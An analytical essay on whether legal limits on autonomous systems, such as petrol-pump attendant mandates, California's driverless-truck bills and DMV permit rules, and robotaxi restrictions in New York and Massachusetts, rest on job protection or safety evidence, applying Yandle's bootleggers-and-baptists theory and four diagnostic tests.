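# Job protection and safety evidence in limits on autonomous systems

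## How to tell job protection from a safety reason

Laws, permits, union contracts and professional licences often keep a person in charge of work that a machine could do alone. A legislature may require a driver in the cab of a truck that steers itself, or allow only licensed people to give medical or legal advice. Trade unions, professional associations and drivers' groups campaign for such rules, usually arguing both that a person on the spot prevents harm and that the rule keeps people in work. Companies that build or buy the machines tend to reply that the safety argument is a pretext for protecting jobs. The reason for a rule affects what could change it, because better safety data should change a rule adopted for safety but will have little effect on one adopted to protect jobs, which an agreement about pay may do much to change.

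An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling or approving each step. An autonomy limit is a law, permit condition, contract clause or licensing rule that stops such a system from acting without a person. A human-presence requirement is an autonomy limit that requires a person on board or on site while the system runs. The job motive is the aim of protecting the work, pay or bargaining power of the people who now do the task. Safety evidence is data or tests that compare harm with and without the system, or with and without the required person.

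### Who can impose a limit

An autonomy limit written into statute covers every operator in the territory, and removing it normally takes another statute or a court. An agency can get the same result through the permits that operators need, and can relax the conditions by its own rulemaking as test results come in. Legislatures and agencies sometimes compete to regulate the same machine. Early in 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles began to discuss rules that would allow heavy driverless trucks on the road. Unions and legislators responded with A.B. 316, a bill requiring a person in the cab of any such vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds or more, as Britschgi (2023) reported in *California Considers Union-Backed Bill Requiring Driverless Trucks To Have a Driver*.

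A union contract binds only the parties that sign it and usually runs for a fixed term, so each renewal reopens the question. It needs no public justification either. A union may bargain for jobs as such, and an employer may buy its consent. Licensing works differently again. An occupational licence is legal permission that a person must have before doing certain work for the public; legislatures create it, and boards drawn largely from the profession commonly run it. Anyone who does the work without the licence commits the offence of unauthorised practice. That offence can restrain a program, or the company behind it, even if the legislators who wrote it never thought about machines. (Whether licensing raises the quality of the work is a separate question.)

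### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known account of how moral and material reasons combine comes from the American economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to have to teach the regulators some economics, but many already knew it. More surprisingly, some industry representatives feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut the legal competition for a day. Yandle counted labour as well as industry among the groups that want this kind of protection, and named technological change as one of the things they want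 protection from.

*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) put Yandle's theory more strictly. Durable social regulation appears when both groups demand it. The Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat, the bootleggers supply money, and neither group can secure the regulation alone. The material interest shows in the details of the rule. Bootleggers will back a ban on Sunday sales but gain nothing from a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's favourite modern case was the 1977 Clean Air Act, in which Congress made every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers, costly equipment that cleans the smoke, even if the station burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups were mostly pleased, and so were the producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states.

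The theory needs two corrections when applied to unions. First, unions often state their material interest openly, while Yandle's bootleggers hide theirs. When A.B. 316 cleared a committee in 2023, according to Britschgi, Teamsters leader Jason Rabinowitz praised it in a press release, citing road safety and the protection of thousands of truck-driving jobs in the same sentence. The union was both Baptist and bootlegger, so whether an interest is hidden has to be established in each case. Second, some rules may have enough public support to last without a material interest behind them, so a case study should find out whether one was needed instead of assuming it, as the theory does.

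A self-interested motive doesn't show that a rule is bad, either. Who benefits from a rule doesn't affect whether a Sunday closing law cuts drunkenness or a second crew member catches errors. People who do a job also know its hazards better than most outsiders. And a company that stands to save a driver's wage has as much reason to overstate the safety of its machine as the driver's union has to understate it. Yandle accepted, following the economist Sam Peltzman, that regulators who must balance competing demands end up serving at least part of the public interest. Motive does help predict which concession or piece of evidence would get a rule dropped.

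### Four tests and three verdicts

Four questions help to separate the job motive from the safety reason.

1. The record test: what do sponsors say on the record? Statutory findings, hearing transcripts and press releases show whether a sponsor gave jobs as a reason openly, gave safety alone, or told different audiences different things. An open statement rules out a hidden motive, though it leaves the weight of each reason unsettled.
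2. The data test: would good safety data lift the rule? The place to look is a threshold (so many miles at such a crash rate), an end date or a scheduled review. Sponsors who care only about harm give up little by including one.
3. The hazard test: does the rule cover the same hazard where no job is at stake? An exemption that follows the jobs and ignores the danger is the kind of detail in which Yandle would look for the bootlegger.
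4. The bargain test: did the objection end once someone guaranteed pay or jobs? If a union drops its objection while the machine and its accident record stay the same, something other than safety was holding the objection up.

Any of these tests can mislead. Legislators seldom put end dates in any statute, so a missing one is weak evidence of job protection. Refusing to add a proposed one is much stronger evidence. Exemptions may reflect the cost of enforcement. A union that expects to lose may trade away a safety demand it sincerely believes in. The tests also apply mostly to a limit's sponsors, while the outcome depends on legislators, agencies and judges as well.

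The verdict on a case depends on what would have happened without the job motive. The job motive is decisive if nobody would have adopted or kept the limit without it, given the same safety evidence. It is contributing if it changed the timing, scope or strength of the limit, but a similar limit would probably have existed anyway. It is not decisive if the limit would have looked much the same without it. The verdict may differ for adopting a limit and for keeping it, since a rule can outlast the coalition that made it. Job and safety motives can both be decisive, as when a bill needs the votes of one bloc that wants to protect jobs and another that wants safety.

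### The petrol-pump bans

For more than seventy years New Jersey and Oregon allowed only filling-station staff to pump petrol. The case doesn't involve AI, but as with limits on autonomous systems, a technology (here, a pump that customers can work themselves) lets a task be done without a paid worker, and the law requires one anyway.

New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949, after Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack that January and undercut other dealers by four cents a gallon. His pumps had automatic shut-offs, with fire extinguishers nearby. Rival dealers challenged his advertising in court, then turned to lawmakers, and a bill was before the legislature by the end of March, as Zimmer (2025) recounts in *Why doesn't NJ pump gas?*. The ban took effect on 28 May. Oregon's ban dates from 1951, according to Brennan (2023) in *HB 2426 -1 Staff Measure Summary*,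 a briefing for Oregon legislators. The American Planning Association counted at least 14 states with such bans in *Self-Service Gasoline Stations* (1950).

The two states differ on the record test. The Oregon Legislature's *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2015) lists seventeen reasons, most of them about fire, fumes, crime, slippery ground and the needs of elderly and disabled drivers. The fourteenth states openly that self-service contributes to unemployment, particularly among young people. New Jersey's 1989 findings, now in the New Jersey Legislature's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), cover much the same concerns but omit unemployment, although the law is in the state's labour title.

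The concealed interest in New Jersey belonged chiefly to the dealers. In *Reingold v. Harper* (1951), the majority of the state's Supreme Court observed that station operators had sponsored the law while professing concern about explosion and fire, but still upheld it by five votes to two. The court's reasoning shows a weakness of the record test. A state could not use its power to regulate safety solely to protect a private group's economic interests, so anyone who wanted the ban had a legal reason to talk about fire. The court also presumed that the legislature had acted properly and asked only whether the law could have some reasonable basis, so its decision to uphold the law is not evidence that fire was the real reason.

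Both states fail the data test. The 1949 New Jersey act, reproduced in full in *Reingold v. Harper* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 1950), consists of a ban, a training rule for attendants and a scale of fines, with no threshold and no end date. Data were already arriving. Insurers had raised liability and property-damage rates for self-service stations by 50 percent in December 1948, and the planners reported in 1950 that the rates were back to normal. The planning director of Los Angeles County, which had many of the country's roughly 200 self-service stations, told them that no serious fire hazard had appeared. The dissent in *Reingold* stressed that an oil-company fire engineer had given New Jersey senators a similar account of California at the 1949 hearing.

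The question came up again in 1988, when a state senator told colleagues that about 80 percent of petrol sold nationally was self-service and that insurance claims showed it to be less hazardous than service by attendants (New Jersey Legislature, *Appendix to Public Hearing*, 1988). An insurance consultant added that the two main rating organisations charged the same fire rates for both kinds of station. The equal rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because insurers filed both kinds under a single code and so had no separate loss figures. They show only that the insurers saw no reason to separate the two. The legislature reaffirmed the ban on self-service the next year.

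Some evidence does support a safety reason for requiring attendants. Security Today's *Gas Station Fire Safety Tips* (2011) mentions isolated reports, from the late 1990s on, of flash fires apparently set off by static electricity while customers were pumping gas. The National Fire Protection Association's *Fires at U.S. Service Stations* puts the toll of all service-station fires in 2004–2008 at two deaths and 48 injuries a year. Those totals mix customers with attendants and cover every cause, so they cannot settle whether having attendants pump gas is safer. But because most drivers in the country pump their own gas, the low death toll shows that any difference in deaths must be very small.

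Other states addressed the fire risk while allowing self-service. Many changed their fire codes to require emergency cut-off switches and regulate the latch that holds a nozzle open, according to Popular Science's *It's illegal to pump your own gas in New Jersey. But why?* Wisconsin approved self-service in 1949 but set a staffing ratio, meaning a required number of people for a given number of machines. Stations needed one supervisor, plus one attendant for every two pump islands if they had no control tower, and cashiers did not count. A Justice Department representative, speaking about the District of Columbia, warned that excessive supervision costs could wipe out the savings that made self-service worthwhile. A staffing ratio can therefore have the same effect as a ban, even where self-service is legal.

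The hazard test is the most informative of the four here. The New Jersey Department of Labor's regulation, *N.J. Admin. Code § 12:196-1.1*, exempts diesel, which fits a fire rule well enough because diesel is much harder to ignite. But it also exempts marine stations and employers' private pumps, where the fuel can be the same petrol. From 2015, Oregon let customers in counties of fewer than 40,000 people pump their own fuel between six in the evening and six in the morning, and two years later it dropped the time limits for small counties in the east of the state. From 2020 it lifted the ban every summer because of heat waves and wildfires, The Chronicle reported. Petrol vapour is no safer in a heat wave or at night in a small town, but pumps are harder to staff then.

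The test can also work in reverse, by asking whether the same people want the same rule where the job exists but the hazard does not. In 2019 the Oregon AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, proposed a ballot measure to limit grocery stores, where checkout poses no fire hazard, to two self-checkout stations each (*Oregon Labor Union Wants Voters to Limit Grocers to Two Self-Checkout Stations*, Willamette Week, 2019).

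Oregon's 2023 repeal is the evidence for the bargain test. House Bill 2426 let every station open up to half its pumps to self-service. The United Food and Commercial Workers Local 555, which represented nearly 800 workers at grocery-store fuel stations, stayed out of the debate while the bill was under consideration. Its political director said the union did so because House majority leader Julie Fahey had given assurances that a separate bill, to help cannabis workers unionise, would also pass. That bill died. Fahey replied that the union was "100% making that up", though she agreed that its lobbyist had hinted at a deal (VanderHart, 2023, *An Oregon union wants to end self-serve fuel, months after it began*). When House Bill 2426 passed, UFCW Local 555 had announced that it had withheld judgment because it expected further worker protections.

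In both accounts of the promise, the union was willing to trade. It wanted the power to organise in another industry, which would strengthen the union but not protect the attendants, so the case fits the test only loosely. That October it filed a petition to restore the ban in a stricter form, without the rural exceptions. In KTVZ's *Just months after Oregon allowed self-service gas statewide*, its spokesman cited disabled access, jobs and safety, and said that human error causes two-thirds of civilian injuries in vehicle fires at filling stations. That figure doesn't show that attendants are safer, because they make errors too. Salem Reporter's *Ballot measures on cannabis unions, higher corporate taxes* shows that by the July 2024 deadline the union had submitted signatures for its cannabis measure, which was backed by more than $2 million, but for none of its other petitions.

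In Oregon, the job motive at least contributed to the ban's survival, and it may have been decisive at the end. The bill passed the House 47 to 10 but the Senate only 16 to 9, according to Canby First's *Oregon Lawmakers Give Motorists Green Light on Self-Serve Gasoline*. Bills need at least 16 votes to pass Oregon's thirty-seat Senate, so union opposition could have stopped the bill that day by changing one supporter's vote. But station owners were short of staff and had pushed for self-service for years, and 60 percent of Oregonians polled in 2021 favoured it. The Oregon Legislature's list of the issues members discussed includes polls, hiring and past emergency waivers, but no fire data.

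The part of the rule that Oregon kept also suggests a purpose other than fire safety. The Oregon Legislature's *ORS 480.332* requires stations to have at least as many attended pumps as self-service ones and to charge the same price at both. A rule meant to prevent fires would hardly allow self-service at half the pumps, but these requirements make sense as a way to protect jobs and access for disabled drivers.

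Dealers' interest in keeping prices up was probably decisive in New Jersey's 1949 ban on self-service gasoline, given how quickly the law followed one low-price competitor. Protecting jobs was at most a contributing motive. It is harder to explain why the ban has lasted. By 1988 many retailers wanted self-service, and the senator who argued for it admitted to enjoying full service.

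## Driverless trucks in California

California already barred heavy autonomous trucks from its roads when the Teamsters, the union that organises truck drivers, began to campaign for A.B. 316 in 2023. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had let companies test self-driving cars with a test driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. But its rules excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, with or without a driver, as well as motorcycles and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. The Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the 2018 rules as focused on safety. From December 2019, lighter autonomous vehicles could make paid deliveries. Companies that wanted to build heavy autonomous trucks tested them in other states.

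### The bills and the vetoes

When the DMV began to consider lifting the ban, unions quickly sought a state law that they said would protect their jobs, Beam (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Their bill, A.B. 316, was looser than the ban in one respect, because it allowed a truck to drive itself if it carried a "human safety operator" trained to operate the vehicle and shut it off. The bill's author, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, told a committee that companies could fully test and deploy their trucks on those terms while the Legislature waited for an analysis of the safety data, according to TTNews.

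In another respect the bill was much stricter, since the DMV would no longer have decided whether to remove the driver. This was a large part of the bill's appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) describes legislators and city officials who thought the department enforced its rules laxly and put business ahead of public safety. San Francisco's fire chief had complained that robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency crews. Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed the DMV's director, a Silicon Valley businessman. Highway safety groups and the Teamsters backed the bill, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. It passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2.

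Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 on 22 September 2023. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called the bill unnecessary because a 2012 law already let the DMV regulate autonomous vehicles and the department could suspend or revoke permits. He separately ordered the state's labour agency to lead talks the next year on how to reduce the effect on employment. The Legislature did not override the veto, although both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed to do so.

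Industry groups had attacked the bill's duration and its premise about jobs. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association said it would have imposed a "permanent ban" on autonomous trucks, as quoted in Truckers News' *CA governor vetos bill requiring drivers in autonomous trucks*. Aguiar-Curry called the word "ban" a mischaracterisation. The text of A.B. 316 falls between these two descriptions. It told the DMV to report to the Legislature by 2029, or five years after testing began if that was later, but this timetable would not have ended the driver requirement automatically. Chris Spear, president of the American Trucking Associations, argued before Congress that autonomous trucks would not displace drivers at all, according to TTNews' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*.

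Ten days after the veto, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The incident bears out Newsom's point that the department could act without a new law, but it also supports his critics' complaint that the department relied on what companies chose to show it.

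Aguiar-Curry's second bill, A.B. 2286, was nearly identical to the first. It required a human operator and a report, due by 2030 or five years after testing began, and the DMV had to recommend whether to remove, modify or keep the operator requirement. The day after the bill passed in August 2024, the DMV published draft rules for heavy trucks. In Teamsters' *Gavin Newsom Uber Alles* (2024), the union's general president, Sean O'Brien, said the draft threatened "good jobs and public safety" and would enrich the governor's friends in the technology industry.

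Newsom vetoed this bill too. Newsom (2024) pointed out that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas, Nevada and Arizona, had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He rejected the idea that the state must choose between protecting workers and leading in technology. He wrote that the bill's backers had not accepted several rounds of amendments offered by his office, but he did not say what the amendments contained.

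The campaign then expanded to delivery vehicles, the subject of A.B. 33. ArcaMax reported that in early 2026 Teamsters California, the union's state body, was leading an effort to require a human operator in autonomous commercial delivery vehicles at all times. Legislators in Texas, Nevada, Colorado and Maryland have also considered bills to require human operators in autonomous trucks.

### The permit ladder

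The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, after a public workshop, a hearing and two rounds of revisions. The rules replace the ban with a series of permits, each of which a company must earn by driving.

A company begins with a permit to test its trucks with a safety driver behind the wheel. It must complete 500,000 miles this way, at least 100,000 of them in California, before it can test with nobody aboard. After another 500,000 miles without a driver, again with at least 100,000 in the state, it can apply for a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Cars and light vans need only 50,000 miles at each stage. Up to four-fifths of a heavy truck's required miles may be driven elsewhere, so companies that tested in other states during the ban can count some of those miles.

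According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must meet mileage requirements and prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Trucks must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and load. They may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuel stations. The much stricter 2024 draft would have limited trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or higher.

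The rules still exclude hazardous materials, oversized loads, bulk liquids, household removals and most passenger vehicles. They also limit remote drivers, who steer or brake from elsewhere, to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift, the same as truckers in a cab. Remote assistants, who advise a driverless vehicle without driving it, need a valid driving licence, but the DMV has told legislators that a foreign one is enough, so the work can be done abroad. That is awkward for the Teamsters, since remote support jobs might have replaced some of those in the cab.

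Previously the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had done so sparingly. Now it can also shrink a fleet, limit the hours, roads or weather in which the fleet runs, or order a person back into the vehicle. The company must submit data to get the restriction lifted.

In August 2026 the first permits went to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, two developers of self-driving trucks. Both must keep a safety driver at the wheel. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Kodiak had only a handful of trucks running, mostly near its office in Mountain View. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

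### The Teamsters' suit

Teamsters California, which represents about 250,000 workers in several industries, objected to the rules as soon as the DMV adopted them. The Teamsters (2026) said in April that the decision put "our streets, our highways, and our jobs in jeopardy" and that companies still would not fully disclose their safety data. On 5 August the union sued in Alameda County Superior Court, asking a judge to set the rules aside.

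The union's central legal claim is procedural. California agencies must carry out a detailed economic assessment of any regulation whose impact exceeds $50 million in its first year. The DMV estimated the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and did no such assessment. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, citing the complaint, reports that the union puts the direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year, and almost $576 million once indirect costs are included. These costs are largely money that truck companies would invest in California, in buildings, trucks, technicians and test drivers. The union's best way to get the rules cancelled is therefore to show how much business they would attract. If it wins, the DMV would have to study the economic effects before trying again, but would not have to require a driver.

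Press reports give two different figures for the jobs at stake. The complaint states that driverless trucks could "eventually wipe out the jobs of more than 200,000" people whom companies employ to drive semi-trucks in California. This figure includes non-union drivers and has no date attached. The complaint's next sentence, which Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) quotes, adds that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers of lighter commercial vehicles, between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds, "could also be impacted". Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* adds the two groups together to reach 400,000 or more. The union did not give this total, which counts drivers who could feel some effect as if they would all lose their jobs.

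The DMV, by contrast, said the rules were unlikely to eliminate jobs in the state. That is reasonable for the first year, because every truck must carry a driver until its maker has covered 500,000 miles, but it is hard to believe as a longer forecast. The union points out in its complaint that companies building these trucks aim to need fewer drivers, and saving a driver's wage is an obvious selling point to hauliers.

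The union presented the suit mainly as a way to protect the public. In the press release from Teamsters (2026), co-chair Peter Finn cited safety concerns about Waymo's robotaxis and said the danger grows with trucks that are up to 16 times heavier and move at highway speeds. The last paragraph before the legal details describes self-driving trucks as an existential threat to members' livelihoods. When DMV director Steve Gordon announced the rules in April, he also linked economic and safety aims, saying that the rules support the industry's growth "by enhancing public safety and transparency".

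### What the crash record can show

California had no heavy autonomous trucks on its public roads until it issued its first permits in August 2026, and the first trucks have drivers on board. Evidence from elsewhere is still limited. The Teamsters' own complaint credits Aurora with a 1,000-mile driverless operation, which shows that the technology works over a long distance but provides almost no evidence of how often it crashes.

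For autonomous vehicles in general, the Assembly Transportation Committee counted 927 crashes that companies had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. These figures do not separate trucks from cars, and because of the ban, none of the California mileage came from heavy trucks. The crash totals also rely on company reports, and without matching national mileage they cannot be converted into a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers.

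Robotaxi results, good or bad, are weak evidence about driverless trucks. A good record on city streets does not show that a loaded truck can stop in time on a motorway, and the Waymo failures that Finn cited against the trucks do not show that another company's truck will make the same mistakes. The hazards also differ in type and severity. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and federal investigators examined whether Cruise's cars were causing such collisions by braking too hard. A car that brakes too readily usually risks a dented bumper, while a truck that brakes too late can kill the people in front of it.

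Fatal crashes are the hardest to learn about because they are so rare. Trucks with human drivers in the United States have about 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a driverless truck's true rate is r per mile, the chance of no fatal crash in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance is 5 percent when rn ≈ 3, so n miles without a fatal crash rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/n. A company that completes every stage California requires has driven one million miles. If it had no fatal crashes, its true rate could still be as high as about 300 per 100 million miles, or about 200 times the human rate. Trucks ten times as deadly as human drivers would complete the million miles without a fatal crash about 86 percent of the time.

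It would take about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show with the same confidence that the trucks are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of a few dozen trucks would need decades to drive that far. A safety driver is also aboard for half the ladder's miles, and the driver's interventions make the software look better than it would be alone.

This is why the 2026 rules require data on more frequent events. At every stage, companies must report crashes, total miles, system failures and vehicles stranded in traffic lanes. Companies still testing must also report hard braking. Such events can reveal a badly performing truck long before anyone dies, though nobody yet knows how well they predict deaths. For the same reason, the Teamsters cannot show that the trucks are more dangerous than human drivers. At this stage, requiring either side to prove its case mostly decides the matter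 in favour of the other.

### Applying the four tests

Reporters disagree about how much the unions helped the old ban survive. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) attributes its survival partly to union objections over jobs, and Engadget attributes it largely to them, but neither cites a DMV document. The result on the record test is therefore mixed, because the official description concerns safety and outside observers add jobs. The ban does poorly on the data test because it had no mileage threshold or end date, although the agency was free to revise it and eventually did.

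The hazard test suggests that the ban was not meant to protect jobs. Besides heavy trucks, the ban covered motorcycles, which few people ride for a living, and dangerous cargo of every kind. The DMV let lighter autonomous vehicles make deliveries, even though that is paid driving work. The ban also stopped companies from testing trucks with a driver inside, which would have been unnecessary if the only aim were to save drivers' jobs. Nobody struck a bargain over the ban, so the test based on bargaining gives no result. Protecting jobs was probably not the decisive motive when the DMV first excluded heavy vehicles, but it may have helped keep them out for so long after other states had let them in.

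The Teamsters sponsored A.B. 316, asked for it as job protection, and praised it for both jobs and road safety, so the record leaves open whether the motive was jobs, safety, or both. A.B. 316 and A.B. 2286 both included a scheduled review, which sponsors who cared only about jobs might have left out. But the review had no safety threshold. A.B. 316 told the DMV to assess employment as well as public safety, so good crash data would not necessarily have been enough to end the requirement for a person in the truck. The review also depended on the Legislature to pay for the report. And since every heavy truck in the state would have had a person inside, Californian data could not have shown how autonomous trucks performed without one.

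The hazard test also suggests that concern about jobs influenced the bill. Much of the anger at the DMV came from robotaxis blocking streets and fire engines, yet A.B. 316 applied only to vehicles over 10,000 pounds. A later bill, S.B. 1246, covered robotaxis. Starting with trucks makes some sense for safety, since a heavy vehicle does far more damage in a crash. That reason is much weaker for the delivery vehicles the union turned to next. A small delivery van may replace a Teamster driver, but it is no more dangerous than a robotaxi of the same weight.

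Neither Newsom's 2023 offer of talks on employment nor his 2024 amendments settled the union's objection. This is weak evidence that the union cared about more than jobs, because no one guaranteed any driver's pay and it had little to accept. By the time the DMV was revising its draft, Shane Gusman, the union's legislative director in the state, opposed even testing, EVMagz reported. That could reflect a sincere fear of the trucks or an effort to block the first step toward deploying them.

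The wish to protect jobs was probably decisive in getting both bills to the governor's desk, because it motivated the sponsor and the campaign. Legislators' distrust of the DMV may also have been decisive, since union influence alone doesn't easily explain 105 votes out of 120. The governor vetoed both bills because of the question of who should regulate the trucks and a wish to keep the industry in California. The safety evidence was no stronger for one bill than for the other.

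The 2026 rules also limit autonomy, by requiring a driver for the first 500,000 miles, but they pass the data test better than anything else in the dispute because companies know in advance what they must do to remove the driver. However, miles measure experience rather than safety, so much depends on how strictly the DMV reviews the safety cases. The exclusions mostly match the risks, since hazardous, oversized and liquid loads are all harder to carry or worse to spill. The safety reason for excluding household moves is less clear, though moving vans spend much of their time on the residential streets that other trucks must avoid. The DMV adopted the rules over the Teamsters' objections and without any deal on pay. Job protection was not decisive here, and its only effect, if any, was to contribute to the long delay before the rules were adopted.

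California could reverse the DMV's rules on driverless trucks in 2027. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks*, reported in March that the trucks had become a test of candidates' loyalty in the race to succeed Newsom. That month Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, wrote that "jobs and safety come first" and that trucks still need drivers, a position Engadget says he took only after pressure from organised labour. According to the Teamsters, he later committed to reversing the DMV's rules. He won the election on 3 November. Kuang (2026), in *It's official*, noted that he had made few other large promises and is unlikely to depart far from Newsom's policies in general.

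A reversal would come after only a few months of testing with drivers aboard, too soon for the crash record to have changed much. Public opinion gives Becerra his own reason for a reversal, since the Teamsters cite a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. But unless the early tests go badly, the main change since April 2026 would be a governor whose position on trucks came from the unions, and protecting jobs would very probably be the decisive motive.

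## Robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts and California

Driverless trucks had barely begun work in California by late 2026, but driverless taxis, or robotaxis, were already common in several American cities. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities by June. *Industry Seeks Massachusetts Foothold for Driverless Cars* (State House News Service, 2026) reported that an MIT transport researcher said in February that 25 states had laws allowing driverless vehicles.

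New York and Massachusetts had no law allowing commercial driverless service, so it stayed illegal unless the legislature acted. Opponents could block it by stopping a proposal or waiting for a permit to run out, without having to pass a rule like A.B. 316. A limit of this kind has no text, findings or hearing of its own, so the evidence of motive comes mostly from what officials and unions told reporters.

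### New York's withdrawn proposal and expired permit

Governor Kathy Hochul's budget proposal of January 2026 would have allowed commercial robotaxi pilots across New York State, except in New York City. She withdrew it on 19 February. Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) quoted her spokesperson, Sean Butler, as saying that after conversations with "stakeholders", including legislators, it was clear that "the support was not there to advance this proposal". Butler did not explain why. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026) attributed the reversal to pushback from lawmakers and labour, and reported that a drivers' group with links to Uber cheered it. Leaving out New York City would fit either a safety or a job-protection motive, since the city has both crowded streets and the country's largest ride-hailing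 market.

Waymo had lobbied for the change. *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company had spent about $1.8 million lobbying Hochul and state lawmakers since 2019. According to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026), Waymo then reported $1.1 million for the first half of 2026, making it the state's ninth-largest lobbying client. Uber ranked second, with $10.3 million. Most of that went to a group that campaigned to change the state's car insurance law, and the group's political committee spent nearly $12 million more supporting Hochul's primary campaign. Uber got most of what it wanted on insurance, while Waymo got nothing. Two campaigns on different subjects are not enough to show that money decided either outcome, and the figures omit union spending.

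To test autonomous vehicles in New York City, a company needs a state permit and then a city permit, which costs $5,000 a year. The city transport department's official record, *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, lists a Waymo permit for eight vehicles that ran until 31 March 2026. Mayor Eric Adams's administration had approved the tests in August 2025. According to Vital City, a policy journal, the cars drove in Manhattan below 112th Street and in Downtown Brooklyn, always with a trained specialist at the wheel, and the department reported no collisions. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, let the permit lapse.

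City officials spoke more openly about workers than Hochul's office had. Vin Barone, a transport department spokesman, said public safety was the top priority in testing, but "any AV policy decisions will center workers and their well-being", according to The City's *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*. Mamdani said a company like Waymo would find a city government "committed to delivering for the workers who keep the city running", including taxi drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* The Transport Workers Union, which represents transit staff, had called on the city to end the tests.

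The trial was much too small for its clean record to prove that the cars were ready for New York, though Waymo's supporters treat it as proof. Even if all eight cars had covered 100 miles every day from the start of August, they would have driven fewer than 200,000 miles. A specialist could also take over whenever the software went wrong. The trial therefore gave the city little reason either to expand the service or to stop it. Renewing the permit would have been the easiest way to learn more, and with eight cars and a person in each, the risk was small. A city worried only about crashes would probably have renewed it, perhaps with more conditions.

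Protecting drivers' jobs was probably the deciding factor for the city, because officials named it as a guiding aim and no bad test result stood in the way of renewal. The evidence is weaker for the state proposal. Labour opposition at least contributed, but some legislators who withheld their support may have had other reasons. Popa also lists an influential taxi lobby among the opponents. Its interest is closer to that of New Jersey's petrol dealers in 1949, who wanted protection from a cheaper competitor, than to that of an employee who fears losing a job.

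### A provision dropped in Massachusetts

Eric Paley, Massachusetts's economic development secretary and an early investor in Uber, told a panel in February 2026 that Waymo's data on fatal crashes made adopting driverless cars a "moral imperative". He compared the cars to a vaccine that could keep 80 percent of people out of the emergency room, and asked whether anyone would withhold it out of concern for emergency-room workers. Waymo announced the same day that it planned to bring its cars to Boston, with specialists driving them until the law changed.

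Two pairs of bills were already before the Legislature. One pair, which the industry supported, would have set up a framework for driverless vehicles and had been in the Transportation Committee for almost a year. The other, which unions supported, would have required a human operator in any autonomous vehicle that carried goods or passengers. The Teamsters' press release (2025) had asked legislators to pass the second pair and reject the first. Darlene Lombos, president of the Greater Boston Labor Council, cited both jobs and safety at a rally that June. She said that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters, and that "the tech is not there", according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). Like the Teamsters' figure for California truckers, the 70,000 figure includes every driver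 in the trade and has no date attached.

In the spring of 2026, Paley's office considered another route, adding a provision for driverless ride services to the Mass Wins Act, the governor's economic development bill. Paley discussed it with labour leaders, who rejected it in meetings in April and May, saying that driverless services could reduce union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport, according to El-Balad's *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (2026). Governor Maura Healey's administration left the provision out, and neither chamber added one.

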